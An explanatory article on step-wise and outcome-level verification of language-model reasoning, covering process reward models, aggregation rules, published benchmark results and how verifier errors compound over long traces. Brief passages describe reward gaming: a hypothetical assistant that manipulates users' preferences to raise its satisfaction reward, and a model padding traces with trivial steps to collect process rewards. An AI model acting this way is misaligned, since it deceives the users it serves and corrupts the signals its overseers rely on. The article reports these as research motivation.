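# Step-wise and outcome-level verification of long chain-of-thought reasoning: how errors compound, and when finer supervision helps or hurts

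## What are step-wise and outcome-level verification?

Step-wise and outcome-level verification are two ways of checking the reasoning that a large language model writes out before it answers a question. Outcome-level verification gives the whole reasoning one judgement, usually about whether the final answer is right. Step-wise verification judges each part of the reasoning separately and then combines the judgements. Developers use both to choose among several attempts at a problem, to steer a model while it is still writing, and to reward it during training. Most of the research is on mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, but since 2025 researchers have also tried both methods on law, medicine and other subjects.

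### A problem in five steps

Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A short example comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released the collection and trained early verifiers on it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).

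Tim replaces his 60-dollar-a-month cable package with streaming. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off if he bundles them. How much does he save? The bundle costs 80% of 20 dollars, or 16 dollars, so streaming costs 26 dollars in total and Tim saves 34 dollars a month.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, print a model's solution that overlooks the word "each". Cut into five steps, it runs roughly as follows:

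1. Tim pays 60 dollars for cable.
2. Netflix costs 10 dollars.
3. The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars.
4. Streaming costs 10 + 8 = 18 dollars.
5. Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

A step is one segment of a trace that a verifier scores separately. Step boundaries mostly follow the layout of the text. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits traces at every blank line, so a step is normally a paragraph. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trains its model to put each step on a new line. Neither method guarantees that a step contains exactly one inference.

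An outcome label indicates whether the final answer is correct. Tim's trace gets the label "wrong" because 42 is not 34. A step label indicates whether one step is correct, so steps 1 and 2 get "correct" and step 3 gets "wrong".

A step can be labelled wrong without containing a false statement. Annotators for Lightman and colleagues marked a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and could choose "neutral" for doubtful cases. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues had a language model label steps for *VersaPRM* (2025), and told it to also reject steps that were irrelevant or hard to verify. Other researchers rate a step by how often new continuations from that point reach the right answer (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025). Two datasets can therefore label the same step differently even if neither contains a labelling error.

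### The first-error convention

Steps 4 and 5 of Tim's trace are hard to label because their arithmetic is correct, but they are useless since they build on the 8 dollars from step 3. Most researchers avoid this problem with what can be called the first-error convention, under which every step after the first wrong one either counts as wrong or goes unchecked. Zeng and colleagues discard every step after the first wrong one. In the phase that produced most of their labels, Lightman and colleagues had annotators stop working on a solution at the first negative step.

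Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. The first is that it makes the comparison between outcome labels and step labels fairer. For a correct solution, both tell you that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both tell you that a mistake exists, and the step labels add only its location. The second reason is that step labels then take little extra work, because a person without an answer key already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

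The convention suits a trace that stays wrong after its first mistake, but not a recovered trace, which corrects its mistake and ends with the right answer. Suppose the model had continued after step 3 with "but that is the price of one service, so the two cost 16 dollars" and had reached the correct answer, 34. The outcome label would be "correct", but the convention would mark everything from step 3 onward as wrong.

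### Four kinds of verifier

A verifier is a model, usually a language model, that reads a question and a trace and estimates whether the trace is correct. An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), is trained on outcome labels and gives the whole trace one score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term ORM more broadly for any model that scores a complete response, including one that predicts human preference. A step-wise verifier, or process reward model (PRM), is trained on step labels and gives each step a score or verdict. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function that splits a trace into segments and attaches a reward to each, which makes an ORM the trivial case with a single reward for the entire trace.

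An outcome verifier still reads all the reasoning. Only its label and its score are coarse.

Each kind comes in two forms. A discriminative verifier outputs a number directly, without writing an explanation. Developers usually build one by training a language model as a classifier. If $f$ is the score and $y$ is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), training minimises

$$-\left[\,y\log f+(1-y)\log(1-f)\,\right].$$

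A discriminative step-wise verifier applies the same loss formula to each step's score and label. Lee and colleagues average this loss over the steps up to and including the first wrong one, so training follows the first-error convention.

A generative verifier writes out its check before giving a verdict. Its score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Lee and colleagues divide this by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because a single written check may contain a mistake, developers sample several and average the scores, and Zhang and colleagues normally use 32.

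On Tim's trace the four verifiers would produce the following. Zhang and colleagues report both outcome scores; the step-wise outputs are invented for illustration.

| Verifier | Output for Tim's trace |
|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome verifier | 0.999 |
| Generative outcome verifier | A written check that finds the bundle should cost 16 dollars, then "No"; average score 0.0015 |
| Discriminative step-wise verifier | 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.60, 0.40 |
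| Generative step-wise verifier | "Correct" for steps 1 and 2, "incorrect" for step 3, then a stop and a final "No" |

In the first row, the discriminative verifier rated a wrong solution as almost certainly correct. But Zhang and colleagues chose this example to show what written checking can catch, so we can't infer from it how often either verifier fails.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design in the last row. Lee and colleagues adopt it and take the trace's score from the verifier's final "Yes" or "No". In the training examples, that verdict is "Yes" only if every step passed, so the verifier learns to reject a trace for a single bad step.

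### From step scores to one score

A discriminative step-wise verifier leaves a list of numbers, and comparing traces requires one number for each. The formula that turns the list into a single score is the aggregation rule. With $T$ steps and step scores $s_1,\dots,s_T$, four rules are common:

| Rule | Formula | Tim's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_T$ | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.045 |
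| Minimum | $\min(s_1,\dots,s_T)$ | 0.20 |
| Mean | $(s_1+\cdots+s_T)/T$ | 3.13 / 5 ≈ 0.63 |
| Last score | $s_T$ | 0.40 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, this wrong solution passes under the mean and fails under the other rules. Lightman and colleagues use the product because it equals the probability that every step is correct, if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. They note that the product slightly disfavours solutions with more steps. The last score, 0.40 for step 5, is a guess, because under the first-error convention a verifier gets no training on steps that follow a mistake.

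A verifier can mark a correct step as wrong (a false alarm) or a wrong step as correct (a missed error). When step scores are combined by product or minimum, one confident false alarm is enough to give a correct trace a low score. Taking the mean reduces the effect of a false alarm, but it reduces the effect of a correctly detected error just as much.

The choice of rule has made only a modest difference to results so far. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Lee and colleagues call the differences among all four rules marginal, though this slightly understates how far the mean fell behind. With sixteen traces per question from the small model SmolLM3-3B, the minimum reached 60.3%, the product 60.1%, the last score 58.6% and the mean 57.8%.

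### What verifiers are for

The simplest use is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes $N$ traces for the same question and the system returns the answer of the trace with the highest verifier score:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,N\}} f(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the question together with the $i$-th trace. The usual baseline is majority voting, which needs no verifier and returns the most frequent answer. Weighted majority voting combines the two: it adds up the verifier scores of all traces that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

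Suppose five traces of Tim's problem end in 42, 42, 42, 34 and 34, with scores of 0.20, 0.15, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.70. Majority voting returns 42, which is wrong. Best-of-N selection returns 34, and so does the weighted vote, by 1.60 to 0.60. If the first trace instead had the score of 0.999 from the table of verifiers, best-of-N selection would switch to 42, but the weighted vote would still return 34, by 1.60 to about 1.40.

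Best-of-N selection picks the trace with the highest verifier score, so it can pick a bad trace that the verifier scores far too high, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Cobbe and colleagues found that results with one of their verifiers improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

A good verifier could find many correct answers that majority voting misses. Lee and colleagues sampled sixteen traces per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a benchmark covering fourteen subjects. At least one trace had the right answer for 86% of the questions, but majority voting returned the right answer for 57%.

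Verifiers can also guide a search while the model is still writing. In beam search, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, the model proposes $N$ versions of the first step, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best $N/M$. The model then writes $M$ continuations of each kept trace, which brings the number back to $N$. This repeats until the traces are complete. With $N=4$ and $M=2$, the system keeps two partial traces each round. A version in which the bundle costs 8 dollars could be dropped at step 3, before the model writes steps 4 and 5.

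Search needs scores for unfinished traces, so step-wise verifiers are the natural choice, but an outcome verifier can also work. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs to predict the final result after every token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes), so it could score a half-written solution.

The remaining use is as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning, where training makes a model more likely to write highly rewarded traces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the outcome reward as 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum over steps, $r_1+\cdots+r_T$. Tim's trace gets an outcome reward of 0, which doesn't show that steps 1 and 2 were correct. With one point for each correct step, it gets 2, and the points for individual steps show where it went wrong. The textbook adds that process rewards are harder to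 collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. For example, a model given one point per correct step could raise its total by padding the trace with trivial truths.

"Supervision" can therefore refer to training either the verifier or the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues use the word only for the labels that train the verifier, and they deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning. A result about which labels produce a better verifier does not establish which rewards produce a better reasoner.

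### A right answer and sound reasoning

People also use verification for two different purposes, to get a correct final answer and to certify that the reasoning is sound. The second matters to anyone who has to rely on the argument itself or who has no answer key.

Tim's problem shows how the two kinds of verification can give different results. Suppose a trace claims that 20% of 20 dollars is 2, so that the bundle costs 18, and then adds 10 and 18 to get 26. The two errors cancel, and the trace still correctly concludes that Tim saves 34 dollars. That is good enough for someone who only needs the number, but the trace should fail as a piece of reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some of their training solutions reached the correct answer by flawed reasoning and still counted as correct.

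ProcessBench is a set of mathematical traces in which people have marked the first wrong step. Lee and colleagues count 15.3% of these traces as having at least one wrong step but a correct final answer. This figure describes the test set, not model output in general. It also combines lucky traces with recovered ones, although a careful reader would reject a lucky trace and might well accept a recovered one.

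How an experiment is graded determines which of the two aims it addresses. Best-of-N experiments normally grade the selected trace by its final answer, so they measure success at getting answers right. ProcessBench can serve either aim. Khalifa and colleagues test verifiers against its labels for the first wrong step, while Lee and colleagues use its labels for whether the final answer is correct.

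The labels can also blur the distinction between checking answers and checking reasoning. In their mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues trained outcome verifiers on one label per trace, but that label recorded whether every step was correct, not whether the final answer matched the key. They could do this because human step labels were available.

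## What evidence made step-level supervision look better?

On hard problems most sampled solutions are wrong, so a verifier learns little from one more outcome label of "wrong". If 90% of solutions fail, learning that a particular one failed gives about 0.15 bits of information ($-\log_2 0.9$). Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake gives another 3.3 bits ($\log_2 10$). Lightman and colleagues make this argument without the numbers, and believe it explains why step labels worked so well for them.

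Another argument for step-level supervision is safety. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction. It could raise its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later shift in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. They present this as a motivation that nobody had yet tested, and their own experiments covered only grade-school arithmetic.

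### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind mainly compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model to write solutions to GSM8K problems. In the step-level version, the model learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions line by line. In the outcome version, the model started from five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, over several rounds. The outcome version needed one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question, while imitation needed hundreds.

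The study measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the system got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning had at least one wrong step. Human raters judged the steps on 200 problems per system.

| Solution-writing model trained on | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
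| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Step-wise verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

Both kinds of training led to similar final-answer errors, but the model trained only on answers reached its answers by worse reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the correct answer of 12.

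The trace errors are rough estimates. The low end of each range counts a mistake only if both raters found it, and the high end counts it if either did, so the raters evidently disagreed a lot. The models in the top two rows also differ in more than their supervision, since one imitated people and the other learned from its own attempts.

The last two rows of the table are a cleaner test of verifiers because only the verifier changes, and the difference between them is small. This isn't very surprising, because the step-wise verifier was the finished outcome verifier trained further on only 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

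The outcome verifier was also a decent step checker. Uesato and colleagues trained it to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a verifier to learn than working out the final answer internally. When they chose training solutions by this verifier's scores instead of the answer key, trace error for the model trained without human solutions fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

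This weakens the case for paying for step labels, at least in arithmetic. But Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising. In mathematics a wrong step usually ruins the answer, so step and outcome labels mostly agree. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4) and harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly eighty times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had.

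The researchers took some care over label quality. Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. Before starting, each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers kept mixing check questions into the work afterwards.

The researchers mostly labelled solutions that their current best verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. But only 14% of the solutions in the resulting dataset reach the correct answer, so they trained the outcome verifier on a different set of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which was about ten times larger.

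In a best-of-N test, each verifier chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The step-wise verifier reached the 78.2% reported earlier, while the outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting. The step-wise verifier beat both at every sample size, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome verifier got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, while the step-wise verifier's accuracy stayed about the same. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) reported the same widening lead with automatically generated step labels.

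Lightman and colleagues also tested the verifiers on recent American school exams and mathematics contests, which came out after they had assembled the model's training data. Each verifier chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome verifier | Step-wise verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
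| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome verifier did worse than simple voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the contest problems. The step-wise verifier came first on all three exams and on the contest problems, although the tests are small. Its lead of almost 18 points over the outcome verifier on calculus amounts to eight questions.

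### Which outcome labels make a fair comparison?

These results don't show how much of the step-level verifier's lead came from the step labels. The two verifiers learned from different solutions, chosen in different ways. The outcome verifier also had a disadvantage that has little to do with granularity, because checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even if it got there through faulty reasoning.

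Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, which had used roughly 200 times less computation in pretraining. People could not label enough data for this, so the large step-wise verifier took their place. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- **Step labels from the large verifier.** It marked each step up to the first wrong one. A step counted as wrong if the verifier gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.
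- **Outcome labels from the large verifier.** A solution counted as correct only if every step passed the same threshold.
- **Outcome labels from the answer key.** A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched.

They trained a small verifier on each set and had it choose among 500 solutions per test problem. The verifiers trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Outcome labels from the large verifier worked noticeably better than those from the answer key.

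This happens because some solutions reach the right answer by luck. When Tim's two errors cancel, the final answer matches the answer key, so the trace is labeled "correct". A small verifier trained on such labels learns to give high scores to solutions with bad arithmetic. A large verifier that catches the first error labels the same trace "wrong".

Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear which outcome labels are the right baseline. Checking final answers is the more obvious form of outcome supervision, but its main weakness is that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck, and they think MATH arguably exaggerates this problem. They prefer the large verifier's outcome labels because they think these better represent subjects where lucky solutions are rarer, but they invite readers to reach their own view.

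When the large verifier supplies the outcome labels, step and outcome supervision use the same standard of correctness, so any remaining gap between them shows the benefit of knowing where the mistake is. With the answer key's labels, the gap also includes the benefit of a stricter standard. This second gap matters to a developer who has an answer key and is deciding whether to pay for step labels. The large verifier's outcome labels were not a cheap alternative to step labels, though, because that verifier was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K.

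Step labels did better in both comparisons, which seems to conflict with the near-tie on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their own results too, a small amount of step-level supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step labels do better only as their number grows. Their explanation is plausible because Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels. But GSM8K is also much easier than MATH, and nobody varied the difficulty and the number of labels separately.

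### Choosing among attempts at a tool-use task

By January 2025, evidence had also come from outside pure mathematics. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 485 questions that a model can answer only by chaining several tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter. One sample question requires finding meat consumption and heart attack rates in every country, then running a linear regression of one on the other. At each step the model writes a thought, picks a tool, writes the tool's input and reads the output.

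People checked the benchmark's answers, but the verifiers' training labels came from a model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each training question, and GPT-4o judged every step and wrote a replacement for each bad one. Nath and colleagues trained outcome and step-wise verifiers on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the resulting 10,342 usable attempts. To test the verifiers, they generated 50 attempts per question, repeatedly drew 30 at random and had each verifier pick the best.

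The step-wise verifier beat the outcome verifier at every data size. With all the data, and attempts from the original Llama model, its picks were correct 42.65% of the time, against 23.89% for the outcome verifier. With attempts from a version of Llama trained on good solutions, it reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead. This was close to the highest score possible, which is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 30 attempts. Its lead was largest on the 62 questions that took nine to twelve steps.

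Finer labels were not always better. The 60.25% accuracy came from using one label for each whole step, including the tool's output. When Nath and colleagues labelled the thought, the choice of tool and the input separately, accuracy fell to 49.48%, about the same as the outcome verifier's. They suggest that very detailed labels are noisy and limit what the verifier can learn.

The aggregation rule mattered even more. In mathematics, the choice among the usual rules had changed accuracy by a few points at most. Here the best rule was the maximum, which gives an attempt the score of its best step:

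| Rule | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.25% |
| Mean | 25.74% |
| Minimum | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

If step scores had been combined by any of the three familiar rules (minimum, mean or product), the step-wise verifier would have scored more than 20 points below the outcome verifier. Nath and colleagues found in individual attempts that the minimum and the mean lower an attempt's score for any wrong step, even if the model recovers and answers correctly. The product is biased towards short attempts.

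Taking the maximum step score ignores bad steps. The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the attempt, where it is a better sign of success. A verifier that judges an attempt mainly by one late step is arguably closer to an outcome verifier than to one that checks the whole chain. Nath and colleagues also picked the winning setup after comparing four labelling schemes and four aggregation rules on ToolComp itself, while the outcome verifier involved no such choices. *ToolComp* is good evidence that step labels can train a useful verifier for tool use, but weaker evidence that the verifier was useful because it checked every step.

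### Fewer labels

The obvious objection to PRM800K was its cost, which Khalifa and colleagues addressed in April 2025 with ThinkPRM, the generative step-wise verifier introduced in the previous section. They had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of PRM800K solutions. They kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, and stopped once they had 1,000. These checks cover about 8,000 step labels, around 1% of PRM800K. Training on them took between half an hour and a few hours, depending on the model.

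Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with majority voting, the same base models before ThinkPRM training, and a discriminative step-wise verifier trained on 712,000 step labels. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 87.3 and 85.7 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed errors. Its base model scored 72.8 and 67.8. ThinkPRM beat the discriminative verifier by up to 8 points.

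Some of the improvement over the untrained models came from giving usable verdicts more often. The smallest untrained model looped, rambled or gave no readable verdict on more than half of the traces. Training cut that share to about 2% and raised the model's F1 from 5 to about 76.

ThinkPRM was also better than the discriminative verifier at guiding the choice of solutions. Beam search on MATH problems was about 5 points more accurate with ThinkPRM. In best-of-N selection, ThinkPRM led by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 on programming problems, although its training data was all mathematics. The tests used only 100 MATH problems, 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the leads amount to between five and nine questions each.

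ThinkPRM and the discriminative verifier it was compared with both learned from step labels, so the gap between them shows the value of writing out the check. Khalifa and colleagues did not train an outcome verifier. The closest they came to testing step labels against outcome labels was in choosing which written checks to train on. Filtering by step labels left 65,000 checks, while filtering by outcome left 128,000 because it kept any check whose verdict on the last step agreed with the answer key. A check could therefore pass the outcome filter after approving the step that went wrong, as long as it rejected the last one. The verifier trained on the step-filtered checks did substantially better in beam search. This supports the idea that step labels carry useful information, but both verifiers in this comparison were step-wise.

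### Short traces and careful labels

All of these experiments used problems with a definite answer, and most used mathematics. The physics and programming tests were small and used verifiers trained on mathematics. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) had already cast doubt on how well such verifiers would generalize. It found that step scores tracked correctness less closely on mathematics datasets outside the verifier's training than on GSM8K and MATH. A broad test across other subjects came only later.

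The labels were also unusually good. They came from people who were screened and monitored, or from a much stronger model that could also correct the steps it rejected. These results don't show how well step-wise verifiers work with cheaper, noisier labels.

In these experiments, nobody trained both a step-wise and an outcome verifier in generative form on the same data. Uesato, Lightman, Nath and their colleagues compared discriminative verifiers with each other. Khalifa and colleagues showed that a step-wise verifier improves when it writes out its reasoning, but an outcome verifier might improve just as much.

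The traces were also short. The human-labelled solutions in Uesato and colleagues' study averaged about six steps. Those in PRM800K averaged about eleven labelled steps, though labelling usually stopped at the first mistake. ToolComp's reference solutions have at most twelve steps, and the partial solutions used for ThinkPRM averaged nine or ten. None of the models that wrote the solutions had been built for long reasoning in which a model tries an approach, abandons it and starts again.

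The results for ToolComp's longest questions are only weak evidence that step-wise checking becomes more useful as traces grow, because those questions were also harder and twelve steps is still not many. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked one step as wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. This problem could matter more on longer traces, but they didn't measure how it changes with length.

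## How do small scoring errors add up over a long trace?

A verifier can be right about nearly every step and still reject most long traces, because each extra step gives it another chance to make a mistake. How much these mistakes matter depends on what the verifier is used for. The rates and scores in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Pass-or-fail checks

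Suppose a verifier checks each step of a trace and rejects the trace if it marks any step wrong. If it mistakenly marks 2% of correct steps wrong, and these mistakes are independent, it accepts a flawless trace of $T$ steps with probability $0.98^T$.

| Steps | Flawless traces accepted, 2% false alarms | Flawless traces accepted, 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
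| 100 | 13% | 82% |

The solver's own mistakes follow a similar pattern. As Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, point out, if a solver has the same chance $p$ of going wrong at every step, the position of its first wrong step has a geometric distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{first error at step } t)=(1-p)^{t-1}p.$$

The position of the first false alarm on a flawless trace follows the same formula. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, the first false alarm comes at step 50 on average, and there is a better than even chance that it comes by step 35. A verifier that stops at the first step it rejects leaves all later steps unchecked.

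Ye and colleagues also tested a real judge, which raised far more false alarms than that. They prompted Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, an open mathematics model, to write a short check of each of 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 129 of them wrong. The judge got 77.4% of the steps right and had an F1 of 40 out of 100. These figures imply that it flagged about 21% of the correct steps and missed about a third of the wrong ones. If its false alarms were independent, a flawless solution of eight steps, about the average length in the test, would pass only 15% of the time.

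Without the written check, the same model judged 83.8% of the steps correctly. Approving every step would have scored 88.9%, so accuracy is not very informative here. The figures imply that this version flagged about 11% of correct steps and missed around 60% of wrong ones. Writing out the check caught more errors but roughly doubled the false alarms, which is a worse trade-off on a long trace than on a short one.

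This judge was a prompted off-the-shelf model, and trained verifiers can do much better. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tested three open step-wise verifiers on long traces with no wrong steps, and they accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the traces. If a verifier rejected a trace for any failed step and its false alarms were independent, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% per step to accept 98% of 50-step traces. Either the best verifier's false alarms are that rare, or they cluster in a few traces.

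Getting every verdict right is harder still, because missed errors count too. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) tested this on artificial logic puzzles by flipping half the statements in correct solutions and asking which were now false. The share of traces with every verdict right fell as the chains grew from one deduction to five (up to 13 steps). But the paper's method, which searches over combinations of verdicts for the whole trace, still did fairly well at five deductions, while the baselines almost never got a whole trace right. So the decline depends partly on how a verifier reaches its verdicts.

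### Accepting a trace and ranking it

A falling acceptance rate is a serious problem when certifying a proof. It matters less when choosing among several attempts, because the verifier also rejects bad traces more often.

If a trace of $T$ steps has exactly one wrong step, and the verifier misses that step 30% of the time, the trace passes with probability $0.3 \times 0.98^{T-1}$. For any $T$, a flawless trace of the same length is $0.98/0.3 \approx 3.3$ times as likely to pass.

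| Steps | Flawless trace passes | Trace with one error passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 25% | 14% |
| 50 | 36% | 11% | 57% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% | 83% |

If half the traces are flawless and half contain one error, about 77% of those that pass are flawless, whether the traces have ten steps or a hundred. But far fewer of the longer traces pass. At 100 steps, both traces in a pair usually fail, so pass-or-fail verdicts can't separate them.

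Sampling more attempts raises the chance that at least one flawless trace passes. With sixteen flawless traces of 100 steps, that chance is about 90% if the false alarms are independent. The constant ratio also assumes that a bad trace has one error, however long it is. If longer bad traces contain more errors, they become easier to tell apart from good ones.

Graded scores avoid most ties. Under the product rule, a run of correct steps scored 0.98 lowers the scores of a good trace and a bad trace of equal length by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But the product shrinks as a trace gets longer, so a long trace can fall below a fixed pass mark even if every step is correct. With a pass mark of 0.5, a trace whose steps all score 0.98 fails once it reaches 35 steps.

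### Traces of different lengths

Best-of-N selection often compares traces of different lengths, and the product rule can rank them wrongly even when the step scores have no random error. A trace of fifty correct steps, each scored 0.98, gets a score of 0.36. A trace of five steps, with four scored 0.98 and one scored 0.5, gets 0.46. The rule therefore selects the short trace despite its doubtful step.

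Whether this is a mistake depends on how often steps scored 0.98 are wrong. If 2% of them are, and errors are independent from step to step, a 50-step trace has only a 36% chance of being flawless. The product is then correct and rightly favors the short trace. The product underrates the long trace only if the verifier gives 0.98 to steps that are almost certainly right, perhaps because its scores rarely go higher. Multiplying fifty such scores turns a small underestimate at each step into a large one for the whole trace.

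One remedy is the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product:

$$\left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_T\right)^{1/T}.$$

The long trace now scores 0.98 and the short one 0.86. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which verifies reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean for best-of-N selection. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking of traces of equal length, but it can overcorrect when lengths differ. For example, a 50-step trace with 49 steps at 0.98 and one at 0.01 has a geometric mean of 0.89, which is higher than that of a five-step trace with every step at 0.85.

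### How each rule responds to length

In the next table, every correct step scores 0.98. The flawed trace has one wrong step, which scores 0.20 and is not the last step.

| Rule | 10 steps: flawless / flawed | 100 steps: flawless / flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0.98 / 0.20 | 0.98 / 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Last score, if later scores stay low after the error | 0.98 / 0.20 | 0.98 / 0.20 |
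| Last score, if later scores recover after the error | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Ye and colleagues score a trace by multiplying its step scores. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the trace score includes every step's error. This explains the slight bias against longer solutions that Lightman and colleagues noted.

**Minimum.** This rule looks immune to length in the table only because the scores there contain no noise. With noise, the minimum is the lowest of $T$ noisy scores, so it tends to fall as the trace gets longer. If the noise follows a bell curve, the decline is modest: the lowest score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the typical one at ten steps and 2.5 at a hundred. Rare but drastic false alarms do much more harm. If 2% of correct steps score below 0.5, the minimum falls below 0.5 in 64% of flawless 50-step traces,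 the same rate as with pass-or-fail checks. Further false alarms in a trace do little extra damage because only the lowest score counts, whereas under the product their effects multiply.

When a trace's score is the mean of its step scores, one fatal error lowers the score of a ten-step trace by about 0.08 and that of a hundred-step trace by less than 0.01. Averaging shrinks the error's effect in proportion to $1/T$ but independent noise only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a single error becomes harder to detect as the trace grows.

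The evidence has settled little about how best to combine step scores. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum on mathematics, but still adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. The maximum did poorly, although Nath and colleagues found it the best rule for tool-use questions.

The last step's score can serve as the score for the whole trace only if it reflects earlier mistakes. Ye and colleagues prompted their judge to assess only the transition from the previous step to the next. A judge that follows this instruction can approve the last step of an argument that already contains a mistake, so its last score would be useless as a score for the trace.

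Other verifiers learn to estimate something different. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score after step $t$ as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the trace so far:

$$q_t=\Pr(\text{final answer correct}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_t),$$

where $x$ is the question and $s_1,\dots,s_t$ are the steps themselves. With this definition, the last score already takes the whole trace into account, and multiplying the scores counts the same doubt many times. Suppose a hard problem gives a solver a 70% chance of success for ten steps, until the eleventh settles it and the chance rises to 100%. The last score is 1, while the product is about 0.03.

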